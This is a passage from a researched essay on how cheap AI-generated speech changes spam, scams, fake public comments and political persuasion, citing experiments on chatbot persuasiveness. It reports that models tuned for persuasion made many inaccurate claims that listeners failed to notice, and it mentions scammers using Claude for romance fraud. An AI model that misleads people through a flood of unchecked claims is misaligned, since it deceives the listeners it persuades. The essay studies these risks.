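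In *Protecting Listeners From Unwanted One-to-One Speech* (2025), Volokh distinguishes speech aimed at one unwilling person from speech that reaches willing and unwilling people alike, which helps separate the two cases. A do-not-call list protects people who don't want calls, and the caller can still speak to everyone else. Banning Paine's book kept it from people who wanted to read it. The cost argument is therefore much stronger when cheap speech burdens people who never agreed to it than when it lets more people read what they choose.

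Cost also restrained speech crudely, because it selected speakers by wealth and popularity, regardless of the merit of what they said. Volokh noted in 1995 that some Ku Klux Klan chapters were dormant largely because they were broke, but lack of money silenced better causes too. Cost did nothing to restrain the American government in the First World War. The first premise of the case for limits, that cost used to restrain mass persuasion, is therefore true mainly of persuaders without much money.

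### What AI adds: cheap conversation

These writers were mostly concerned with cheap publication. In 1995, Volokh briefly mentioned bulletin boards, mailing lists and newsgroups but didn't discuss them further for lack of space. Trolls can reply to people, but until recently, answering someone's particular objection took another person's time. An AI can now answer a person's objections throughout a whole conversation for a few cents.

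Herbert Simon came closest to anticipating AI persuasion with his example of a fast-talking salesman, but a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, far more than the few customers a salesman can reach. His advice to wait still partly helps, because more than half of the chatbot's effect in the tuition experiment had faded a month later.

Cheap chatbots also make Volokh's worry about targeted political ads more serious. A campaign that targets small groups has to write an ad for each group, and everyone in that group sees the same ad. A chatbot can give each voter a different argument in private, which makes it harder for journalists and opponents to notice when the arguments contradict each other.

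Governments that flood online discussion with posts may have less use for cheap persuasion. In a passage that Wu quotes, King and colleagues explain that letting an argument die or changing the subject usually works better than picking an argument and angering people. Making arguments cheaper doesn't remove the risk of angering people, but a patient chatbot may anger them less than a hired commentator would. The tuition chatbot, for example, began by conceding that its opponent had a fair point.

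The argument from cost applies most clearly to AI that contacts people uninvited. It is harder to apply to a popular chatbot, where persuasion costs least, because users start the conversations themselves. They are willing listeners, like Paine's readers, unless the company has given the chatbot a hidden aim.

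## How was spam contained, and who cannot use the same defences?

Spam, the junk email that Volokh told readers not to fear, was an early test of what happens when contacting strangers costs almost nothing. By June 2004, about 65% of all email was spam, according to an industry estimate that the security researchers Laurie and Clayton cite in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They calculated that the average user was sent about 80 spam emails and 45 legitimate ones a day. Email survived because providers learned to filter out most of the spam.

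### How spam made money

In 2008, computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that sent spam without their owners' knowledge. They changed the links in some of its emails so that people who clicked a pharmacy ad reached a harmless copy of the site. Over 26 days, they counted how many people got through each stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
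| Emails sent | 347.6 million | |
| Emails accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The copied site showed an error message at checkout, so nobody knows how many of the 28 would have paid. If all of them had, the campaign would have earned $2,732, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million emails at the time, so a customer would have paid about ten times the campaign's earnings to send them. The researchers suspected that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, using computers that cost them nothing. They estimated that the whole network earned about $7,000 a day from the campaign, but warned against applying their figures to other kinds of spam.

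*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million a year worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for each dollar of revenue, and the real ratio is higher because the revenue is worldwide but the costs are only for the United States. Almost all of this harm comes from the time spent deleting spam and the money spent blocking it, rather than from people believing what they read.

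### Charging the sender

Since each email earned so little, a tiny charge would have made Storm's campaign unprofitable. At a thousandth of a cent per email, the operators would have owed $3,476, more than they could have earned. Someone sending 60 emails a day would have paid 22 cents a year. But a charge in real money needs a system for collecting it from every sender. Laurie and Clayton remark that almost nobody wanted such a system except people hoping to collect a handling fee.

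*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) had proposed making senders spend computing time instead. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. The puzzle might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. In the simplest version, the sender finds a square root modulo a large prime number, which takes about a thousand multiplications, and the recipient checks the answer by squaring it, which takes one.

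Each new message needs a new puzzle, and solving many at once saves no time. If each puzzle took ten seconds, a person writing to a colleague would hardly notice the delay, but a computer running nonstop could send only 8,640 emails a day. Dwork and Naor also allowed for legitimate bulk mail. Recipients could exempt people and mailing lists they knew, and a trusted agent could use a secret shortcut to approve other large mailings for a fee.

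Spammers could get around the puzzles by solving them on other people's computers. Storm's pharmacy campaign used about 31,000 infected machines. At ten seconds per email, the puzzles for its 347.6 million emails would have taken one computer 110 years. Split among the infected machines, they would have taken each one about 31 hours, spread over 26 days.

Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, assuming that spammers controlled a million computers. To meet that target, each machine could send at most 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. An ordinary computer sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so it would have to spend almost six hours a day on puzzles.

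Many honest users would have been worse off than that average suggests, because people send email in bursts. Laurie and Clayton looked at the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The six-minute puzzle, which amounts to a limit of 11 emails an hour, would have hindered 13% of them. Even a looser limit of 83 an hour, which Laurie and Clayton calculated by assuming that spammers had to buy their own machines, would have affected 5%. According to CircleID, a website about internet infrastructure, Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers made the idea unusable for email.

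A better-designed charge would fall only on unwanted messages. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, proposed an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that a stranger must put at risk to deliver a first message. They argue that this is better than a tax, which can block valuable messages and let harmful ones through. If the bond is five cents and only one recipient in a thousand claims it, an honest sender loses almost nothing. Storm, which needed about 12.4 million emails to make one sale of roughly $100, would have lost $620 in bonds per sale. But bonds, like charges, need a payment system that most senders and recipients have joined, and a spammer who controls someone's computer might be able to spend the owner's money. Email providers never widely adopted bonds.

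### What the law achieved

The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows unsolicited commercial email but requires an accurate sender and subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law alongside other agencies. The FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) concluded that the law was effective because many legitimate marketers complied, and officials and internet providers had brought more than 50 cases against violators.

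The FTC was partly assessing its own work, and its evidence supports a more modest conclusion. In announcing the review, it distinguished legitimate marketers from "outlaw" spammers, who ignore the law, hide their identities and may infect people's computers. It suggested that technology may be the most useful tool against the outlaws. The review also credits better anti-spam technology for the fall in the amount of spam reaching inboxes. The law worked on companies with a name and an address, but the Storm botnet, which had neither, was sending hundreds of millions of emails four years after the law took effect.

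### Filters and reputation

Filters reduced spam without the spammers' cooperation. In 2003 tests cited by Laurie and Clayton, the best commercial filters cut spam to 6% of the volume of a user's legitimate email, or fewer than three emails a day for the average user. In the Storm experiment, about seven in 100,000 pharmacy emails sent to test accounts reached the inbox at Gmail, two in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail.

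Some filters check an email's content. Storm built its emails from templates, filling the gaps with words and links from a list, so a provider that had seen a few copies could recognise later ones. Others check the sender. Blacklists record the internet addresses of computers that have sent spam, and many mail servers refuse all email from those addresses. Of the Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% were on one such blacklist at some point. Most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and half of the rest were listed within an hour and a half.

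The FTC hoped to go further by authenticating the domain shown as an email's source, such as a company's web address, and then giving each domain a reputation that the sender could lose. New senders start without a good reputation, which is a real disadvantage for honest newcomers, but it affects far fewer people than requiring senders to solve puzzles would have.

### The three banks

Spammers who sell goods also have to collect the money. Researchers who bought products advertised in spam found that three banks handled payments for 95% of the spam that sells goods (Virus Bulletin, *95% of spam monetized through three banks*, 2011). The banks were in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis.

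Banks were the hardest part of the business to replace. A spammer who lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar and choose from thousands of hosting companies. Opening an account that accepts credit cards took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly handle such customers. When the researchers kept buying for four more months, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the sample. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks, since issuers could update a blocklist faster than a seller could open a new account.

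Virus Bulletin cautioned that spammers had recovered from serious blows before, and that much spam doesn't directly sell anything. The second point matters most for persuasion, because a propagandist who wants people to stay home on election day doesn't ask them for a payment that could be blocked.

### What carries over to AI

Every defence that worked against spam acted on delivery, the sender's identity or payment. Nobody tried to stop spammers from writing email. This is some, but not very strong, evidence for restricting deployment rather than capabilities, because spammers never had to write much. A spammer wrote one email and copied it 347 million times. Limiting the ability to write would have been useless against spam, but it might do more against persuasion that depends on writing something different to each person.

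AI weakens content filters because it can give every recipient a different email. But at a hundredth of a cent per email, wording all of Storm's pharmacy emails individually would cost about $35,000. That is roughly 13 times what the campaign could have earned, so the spammer would need at least 13 times as many buyers to break even. Getting past the filters might bring in that many, since so few of Storm's emails reached an inbox. Still, five cents or even a hundredth of a cent is only "near zero" when each message is worth much more than a Storm email.

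Blacklists, authentication and payment controls don't depend on wording, so better writing doesn't directly defeat them. A well-written email from a blacklisted computer still gets blocked. AI is a greater threat where the sender already has a good reputation, as with a hijacked account, or where the channel has no reputation system.

### Why scammers told obvious lies

AI makes a bigger difference after someone answers. Many fraudsters used to claim that they were in Nigeria and needed help moving millions of dollars, even though "Nigerian scam" had become a common name for this kind of fraud. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) reports that 51% of the scam emails in one catalogue mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. Scammers who can invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could easily have named a different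 country.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explains this with a model of the money and time a scam requires. The first email is nearly free, but each reply begins a long exchange that takes up the scammer's time. Most people who reply will become suspicious and drop out before paying. An absurd story puts those people off at the start, so the scammer's time goes to the most gullible.

In the model, a share *d* of people are viable targets, meaning that they will eventually pay. Pursuing a viable target brings a net gain *G*, and pursuing anyone else loses the cost *C*. Pursuing everybody is profitable only if

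*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If one person in 100 is a viable target, an attacker profits only if the gain from a victim is more than 99 times the cost of a failed attempt. At $20 of labour per failure, a victim has to be worth more than $1,980. If AI cuts the cost to 50 cents, a victim worth $50 is enough.

The cost of handling replies also affects which story a scammer tells. Suppose a plausible email gets 1,000 replies, ten of them from people who will pay $1,000, while an absurd one gets 50 replies, five of them from people who will pay the same amount. The plausible email brings in $5,000 more, but the absurd one is more profitable if handling the extra 950 replies costs more than that.

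| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per reply | Profit at 50 cents per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 10 | –$10,000 | $9,500 |
| Absurd | 50 | 5 | $4,000 | $4,975 |

With human labour, the plausible email loses money and the absurd one makes a profit. Once a reply costs less than about $5.26, the plausible email is more profitable. It has twice as many victims and lacks the obvious lie by which everyone else used to recognise the scam.

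Costs also protect people with unusual weaknesses. In one of Herley's examples, the gain from a victim is nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer is fairly good at guessing who is viable, meaning who will pay. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue 82% of the viable targets. If only one in 100 is viable, that falls to 34%, because finding the others would waste too much effort on people who won't pay. But if the cost of a failure then falls by nine-tenths, the share returns to about 80%, so a story that works on very few people becomes worth trying on most of them.

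Herley argued that diversity protects people more than strength does. In his model, everyone in a population could be vulnerable to one of 10,000 different scams, and scammers would still catch fewer than 1% of them, because finding the right victims for each scam costs too much. Cheap conversation removes much of that cost, and an AI can also change its story partway through instead of committing to one scam per person.

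In August 2025, Anthropic reported that romance scammers were using its Claude models, through a Telegram bot, to write emotionally convincing replies to their targets. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) draws on interviews with people who had worked in scams that build a romantic relationship before asking for money. Most of the labour was text conversation of a kind that AI can do. In the study's week-long blinded trial, participants trusted an AI partner more than a human one and complied more often with a harmless request from it.

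This is good evidence that AI can do the expensive part of the work, but it doesn't show how much fraud AI has added. Reported losses were rising before chatbots, and victims often can't tell whether they were talking to a machine. Some costs also remain. Herley notes that few programs "output cash", and that emptying a bank account means recruiting people to move the money. Banks and payment companies can therefore still interrupt a fraud even if the conversations cost nothing.

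### Institutions that have to read their mail

An email provider can delete a million suspicious messages and apologise for the few it got wrong, but some institutions can't. American agencies that propose a rule generally have to invite public comments and respond to the significant ones. Legislators are expected to hear from constituents they have never met. A software project that ignores messages from strangers may miss a report of a dangerous flaw.

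The fake comments on the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules in 2017 went far beyond the stolen identities that Wu described. A 2021 report by the New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry, which wanted the rules repealed, accounted for about 8.5 million. A 19-year-old college student used software and made-up names to submit over 7.7 million comments supporting the rules.

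None of this required a language model. It probably changed few minds at the commission, which repealed the rules, but it did other damage. Reading 22 million comments at 30 seconds each would take one full-time employee about 92 years, and officials who give up and skim are less likely to find the comment from a small company that has spotted a real problem. People whose names appeared on comments they never wrote were wronged even if no official read them. Genuine comments also become easier to dismiss once everyone knows that most comments are fake.

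Rao and Reiley found that spam costs recipients far more than it earns senders. The imbalance can be even greater with a flood of comments, because an institution with a duty to read them can't reduce its costs by ignoring the sender. If an AI writes a comment for a cent and an employee paid $30 an hour spends two minutes on it, each cent the sender spends costs the institution a dollar. The institution bears that cost even if the employee rejects the comment and gives it no further attention.

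The 2017 comments were fairly easy to spot because many repeated stock wording, a clue that AI removes. To test whether legislators' offices could tell AI emails from human ones, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 American state legislators emails on several policy issues, some written by students and others by GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The reply rate for the AI emails was less than two percentage points lower. A reply doesn't prove that the office believed a constituent had written, since staff may answer everything with a form letter. But the result does show that a model much weaker than today's could take up staff time at almost the same rate as a real person.

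Opponents of a clean-air rule in Southern California used similar methods in earnest in 2025, when they sent the regional air-quality agency more than 20,000 comments about its plans for gas appliances through an AI-assisted platform. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, some said they had not written. This case is harder to judge than the student's invented names, because AI can also help real residents express a view they hold. A filter that removed every comment written with AI would silence those residents too, especially people who don't write English easily. The agency needs to know whether each person agreed to send the comment, and it can't tell that from the wording.

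### When effort stops being a signal

Institutions also used to learn something from the effort behind a message. A legislator could tell from a handwritten letter that someone cared enough to spend an hour on it. When a cover letter was tailored to the job, the employer knew that the applicant had read the advertisement and could write. Economists call such effort a costly signal, and it works only if the people worth hearing from find the effort easier or more worthwhile than everyone else does.

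Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short-term jobs. They scored how closely each application was tailored to the job. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with tailored applications before language models arrived, but not afterwards. Using a model of the market, Galdin and Silbert estimated that if written applications stopped carrying any information about ability, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

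Those two percentages come from a simulation, so they are less certain than the change in what employers would pay for. The harm also differs from fraud, since every applicant may be telling the truth. Able workers lose because they can no longer show their ability. No single applicant can fix this by refusing to use AI, because the employer can't tell who refused.

Open-source software projects have had the same trouble with reports of security flaws. Writing a convincing report used to require some understanding of the code. Now someone with no such understanding can have a chatbot write the report and hope for a reward, while the volunteers who maintain the project may need hours to find that the flaw doesn't exist. After a run of such reports, Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, ended the project's cash rewards for bug reports at the end of January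 2026.

Like cutting off the spammers' banks, ending the rewards works by removing the money that most people who send junk reports want. The drawback is that some honest researchers want money too. This defence also requires a reward to withdraw. The air-quality agency could not use it because it paid nobody for comments, and the senders wanted to influence a rule.

Software projects, unlike agencies, can also ask for a short program that triggers the reported flaw. Such a program is hard to produce if the flaw is imaginary, and a maintainer can run it quickly. This comes close to what Dwork and Naor hoped for in 1992. Their puzzles served only as a deterrent, and they hoped someone would find a version in which the sender's work was useful in itself. Employers can similarly set a supervised test. But a citizen who says that a new rule will close her shop has no equivalent proof to offer,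 and demanding evidence from her would favour companies that can afford to hire experts.

Legislators can check whether a sender lives in their district, and agencies could ask commenters to confirm their identity. That would stop most invented names and many stolen ones, but it would also discourage people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as employees who want to report what their company does. It also wouldn't stop a campaign from recruiting 20,000 real people who each approve an AI-written comment with one click.

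Agencies can also use AI to read comments. A model that groups comments by argument could reduce 20,000 of them to a few dozen points, each with a link to the originals, and would cost far less than staff time. This suits agencies better than legislators, because an agency has to answer arguments, and receiving an argument 5,000 times doesn't make it stronger. A legislator wants to know how many constituents care and how much, and a summary can't show that when the letters took no effort to write.

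## How persuasive is AI once someone is listening?

Most defences against spam work before anyone reads the message. Once a person is reading and replying, acceptance is the only one of the four steps of persuasion left, and experiments can measure it fairly well. In the largest experiments, a conversation of around ten minutes with an AI moves people roughly ten points on a 100-point scale of agreement with a political statement. Skilled humans in the same setting move them less. Most of the change fades within months.

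### The standard experiment

Participants first rate how much they agree with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a persuasive conversation or to a control group, which might chat with an AI about something other than politics. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. If both groups start with the same average rating, and the group that had the persuasive conversation ends at 60 while the control group ends at 50, the effect is ten points. The control group matters because some people change their rating even if nobody has tried to persuade them.

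A ten-point effect is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved ten points or that a few people moved much further. It doesn't show how many people changed sides, so some researchers also count how many go from opposing a policy to supporting it.

### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest set of these experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from British adults, who talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The table shows how much each feature added to an average effect of 9.4 points.

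| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 |
| Two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training | +3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | +2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | +0.4 |

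Larger models are more persuasive, but if the trend continued, training with a hundred times more computing power would add only about 3.2 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version. The two were probably the same size, so the gain probably came from post-training alone. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which by outside estimates took five to twelve times as much computing power to train.

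Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how much a reply will change the listener's mind. They trained it on 56,283 conversations with measured effects. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This method made Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference.

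The Llama result is a problem for any limit that works by holding back the largest models. But the method also needs data. At the $2.39 per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid on Prolific, 56,283 conversations would cost about $135,000. A national campaign or a government could afford that, but most internet trolls couldn't. A company with a popular chatbot could survey its own users instead.

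Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Some strategies from the psychology of persuasion did worse than no strategy, including appeals to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out people's experiences and listens without judging.

Personalisation had the smallest effect, whether the researchers put the participant's stated views into the model's instructions or also used details such as age and party in training. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people about three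 points more than a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar gap with GPT-4.5, so the advantage of conversation is probably real.

Combining the best model, training and instructions would move people about 16 points on average, and 26 points if they initially disagreed. The researchers estimated this by picking the most persuasive combinations in one part of their data and measuring their effects in the rest, which guards against choosing combinations that only did well by chance.

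### The loss of accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its checkable claims rose from fewer than ten per conversation to more than 25, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The March 2025 version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version.

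In the most persuasive combinations, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. Across all conditions, it averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, and 16% were inaccurate. A listener in the most persuasive combinations therefore heard nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, inaccuracy didn't predict persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

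The imitation training raised the accurate share of models' claims by almost five percentage points without changing how persuasive they were. This is encouraging for anyone who wants honest chatbots, but it suggests that training models to be accurate would do little to limit their persuasiveness.

### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The chatbot had instructions to stay respectful and factual. It raised support for its candidate by about two to three points on a 100-point scale, with larger effects on people who had opposed that candidate. The Star's *Studies* (2025) puts the shift among Trump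 supporters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot at almost four points.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by up to ten points before the 2025 elections. David Rand, a senior author of the study, told reporters that roughly one in ten respondents there switched their answer when asked how they would vote that day. The effects also reached double digits on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts.

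One likely reason for these differences is how much people already knew. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and by 2024 most Americans had heard a lot about Donald Trump.

Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Its effects therefore didn't depend on hiding this aim, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would prevent them.

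### AI against expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders of increasing skill. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants discussed British policy, except for a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

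| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers tried hard to give the debaters a fair chance. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

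Forty-three debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI in the same experiment was still 4.1 points more persuasive than they were.

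### How AI's advantage works

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to throughput, the amount of text a persuader delivers in a given time. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Over an average conversation, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words and a coached debater wrote fewer than 300.

Longer replies have room for more claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of such claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, so groups that made more claims might have been more persuasive for other reasons.

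The researchers therefore also ran a direct test, in which they throttled the AI to human speed and length. Delaying the replies was simple, but shortening them was harder because some models kept writing more than their instructions allowed and others wrote less. Each day, the researchers calculated a new target length for the remaining messages:

new target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average message length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already collected. With *E* at 51 words, a model averaging 60 words at the halfway point would get a new target of (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words.

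The throttled AI averaged 55 words per reply, with a delay of 92 seconds, and made about 12 claims per conversation. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its conversations had about as many turns as before, so people hadn't simply stopped engaging. Listeners rated its arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by about the same amount. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell by about half as much.

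This is good evidence that throughput causes the AI's lead, although the test changed speed and length together and so can't separate their effects. The number of claims may not fully explain the lead. The coaching figures imply that coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with a throttled AI that made about 12. Skilled humans may persuade more with each claim. Long, fast replies may also help the AI by leaving people less opportunity to think of objections.

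Even if the number of claims is what makes AI persuasive, the reason is unclear. Each claim might persuade people a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, but the last would be the most worrying, because bad arguments would then work as well as good ones.

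Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 is perfect) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Capping the length and speed of the AI's replies made it only as persuasive as a coached elite debater, who earned £30 an hour plus bonuses. Such a cap would therefore remove the AI's advantage within a conversation but not its cost advantage.

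Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the work, doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because people could use conversations labelled with their effects to train more persuasive models.

### Does more information always help?

Packing in facts did not make AI more persuasive in every experiment. Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the *Science* experiments and found no overall gain over a plain request to persuade. The instructions seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 a little, but they cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11.

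The researchers also had an AI rate 4,790 conversations on their use of ten persuasive techniques. Citing sources and numbers had no measurable relationship with how much people changed their views. The technique most strongly associated with persuasion was suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative. But a chatbot may be more likely to suggest an action once someone has started to agree, so this association doesn't show that the suggestion persuaded them.

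The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things. A chatbot can make dozens of checkable claims without naming a source, so a low rating for sources and numbers doesn't necessarily mean low claim density. But this difference doesn't explain the GPT-5 result as well. Telling a model to use more facts doesn't make every model more persuasive, and a developer can't assume that removing those instructions would make its model less persuasive.

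### Why an earlier review found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. It measured the difference as Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by how widely individual results vary. The result was 0.02, and 0.2 is usually considered small.

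The studies in the review differed from the later experiments. Seven of the review's 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, so the AI couldn't answer objections or keep adding claims. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025. Two used ratings of how persuasive a message seemed instead of measuring changes in opinion.

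The results behind the average also vary widely. In one of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), persuaders pushed people towards right or wrong answers in a ten-question quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who earned money for succeeding. People chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35% when a human did. But Claude's influence, unlike the humans', waned during the quiz, apparently because people learned that its advice was unreliable. This is reason to doubt that the effects of single conversations simply add up when someone keeps talking to the same chatbot.

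Another of the seven was the tuition experiment, in which the chatbot and the video were about equally persuasive. When Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison in August 2025 with four newer models, the chatbots raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points on average, and a video raised it by 13.5. The newer chatbots also wrote more, with a median of 614 words per conversation, up from 258 in the earlier experiment. This fits the throughput explanation, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

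The evidence that all seven newer models beat campaign ads is weaker than it sounds. On the minimum wage, chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points and an ad by 5.9, but the ad figure comes from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants, because a technical fault replaced the new experiment's ad with a blank page. Three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, were never tested against an ad in the same experiment. They were roughly as persuasive as the models that were, so they would probably have beaten the ads too.

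In *AutoSynthesis* (2026), Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues had an AI system search for studies and repeat the meta-analysis. It found a small AI advantage (*g* = 0.14). They describe this as similar to the earlier result, but readers would draw different conclusions from the two. The automated result also needs some caution, because one of its eight studies didn't belong in the analysis, as it measured which messages people preferred.

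The review and the newer experiments are therefore compatible. Older models writing single messages were about as persuasive as people, while newer models in conversation are more persuasive than the ads and experts researchers have tested them against.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns and charities usually want people to do something, such as vote or give money. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. A seven-minute conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

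Different chatbots did best at changing opinions and at getting petition signatures. Telling a chatbot to focus on facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies, including emotional appeals and helping people plan when and how to act, raised signing by 24 points.

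One explanation is that persuading and mobilising work on different people. In these experiments, opinions changed most among people who didn't yet support the cause, while signing rose most among those who already did. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament doesn't need more facts, but may need prompting to sign.

Across versions of the chatbot, effects on attitudes and effects on signing had no detectable correlation. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because one experiment compared just 15 versions and the other eight, and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, which left little variation for a correlation to show up in. But the result is a good reason not to judge one effect by the other. A company that tests its models only for changes in opinion could miss the ones that are best at getting sympathisers to act.

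The comparison with expert humans also tested whether people would act. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to get people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over a control group, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. But the canvassers had to type, and they might do better in person because they are used to talking. Giving away part of a small bonus is also much easier than setting up a monthly donation.

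### How long the effects last

About a third or more of the effect on political opinions usually survives for a month, but much less remains after that.

| Conversation | Time since it took place | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
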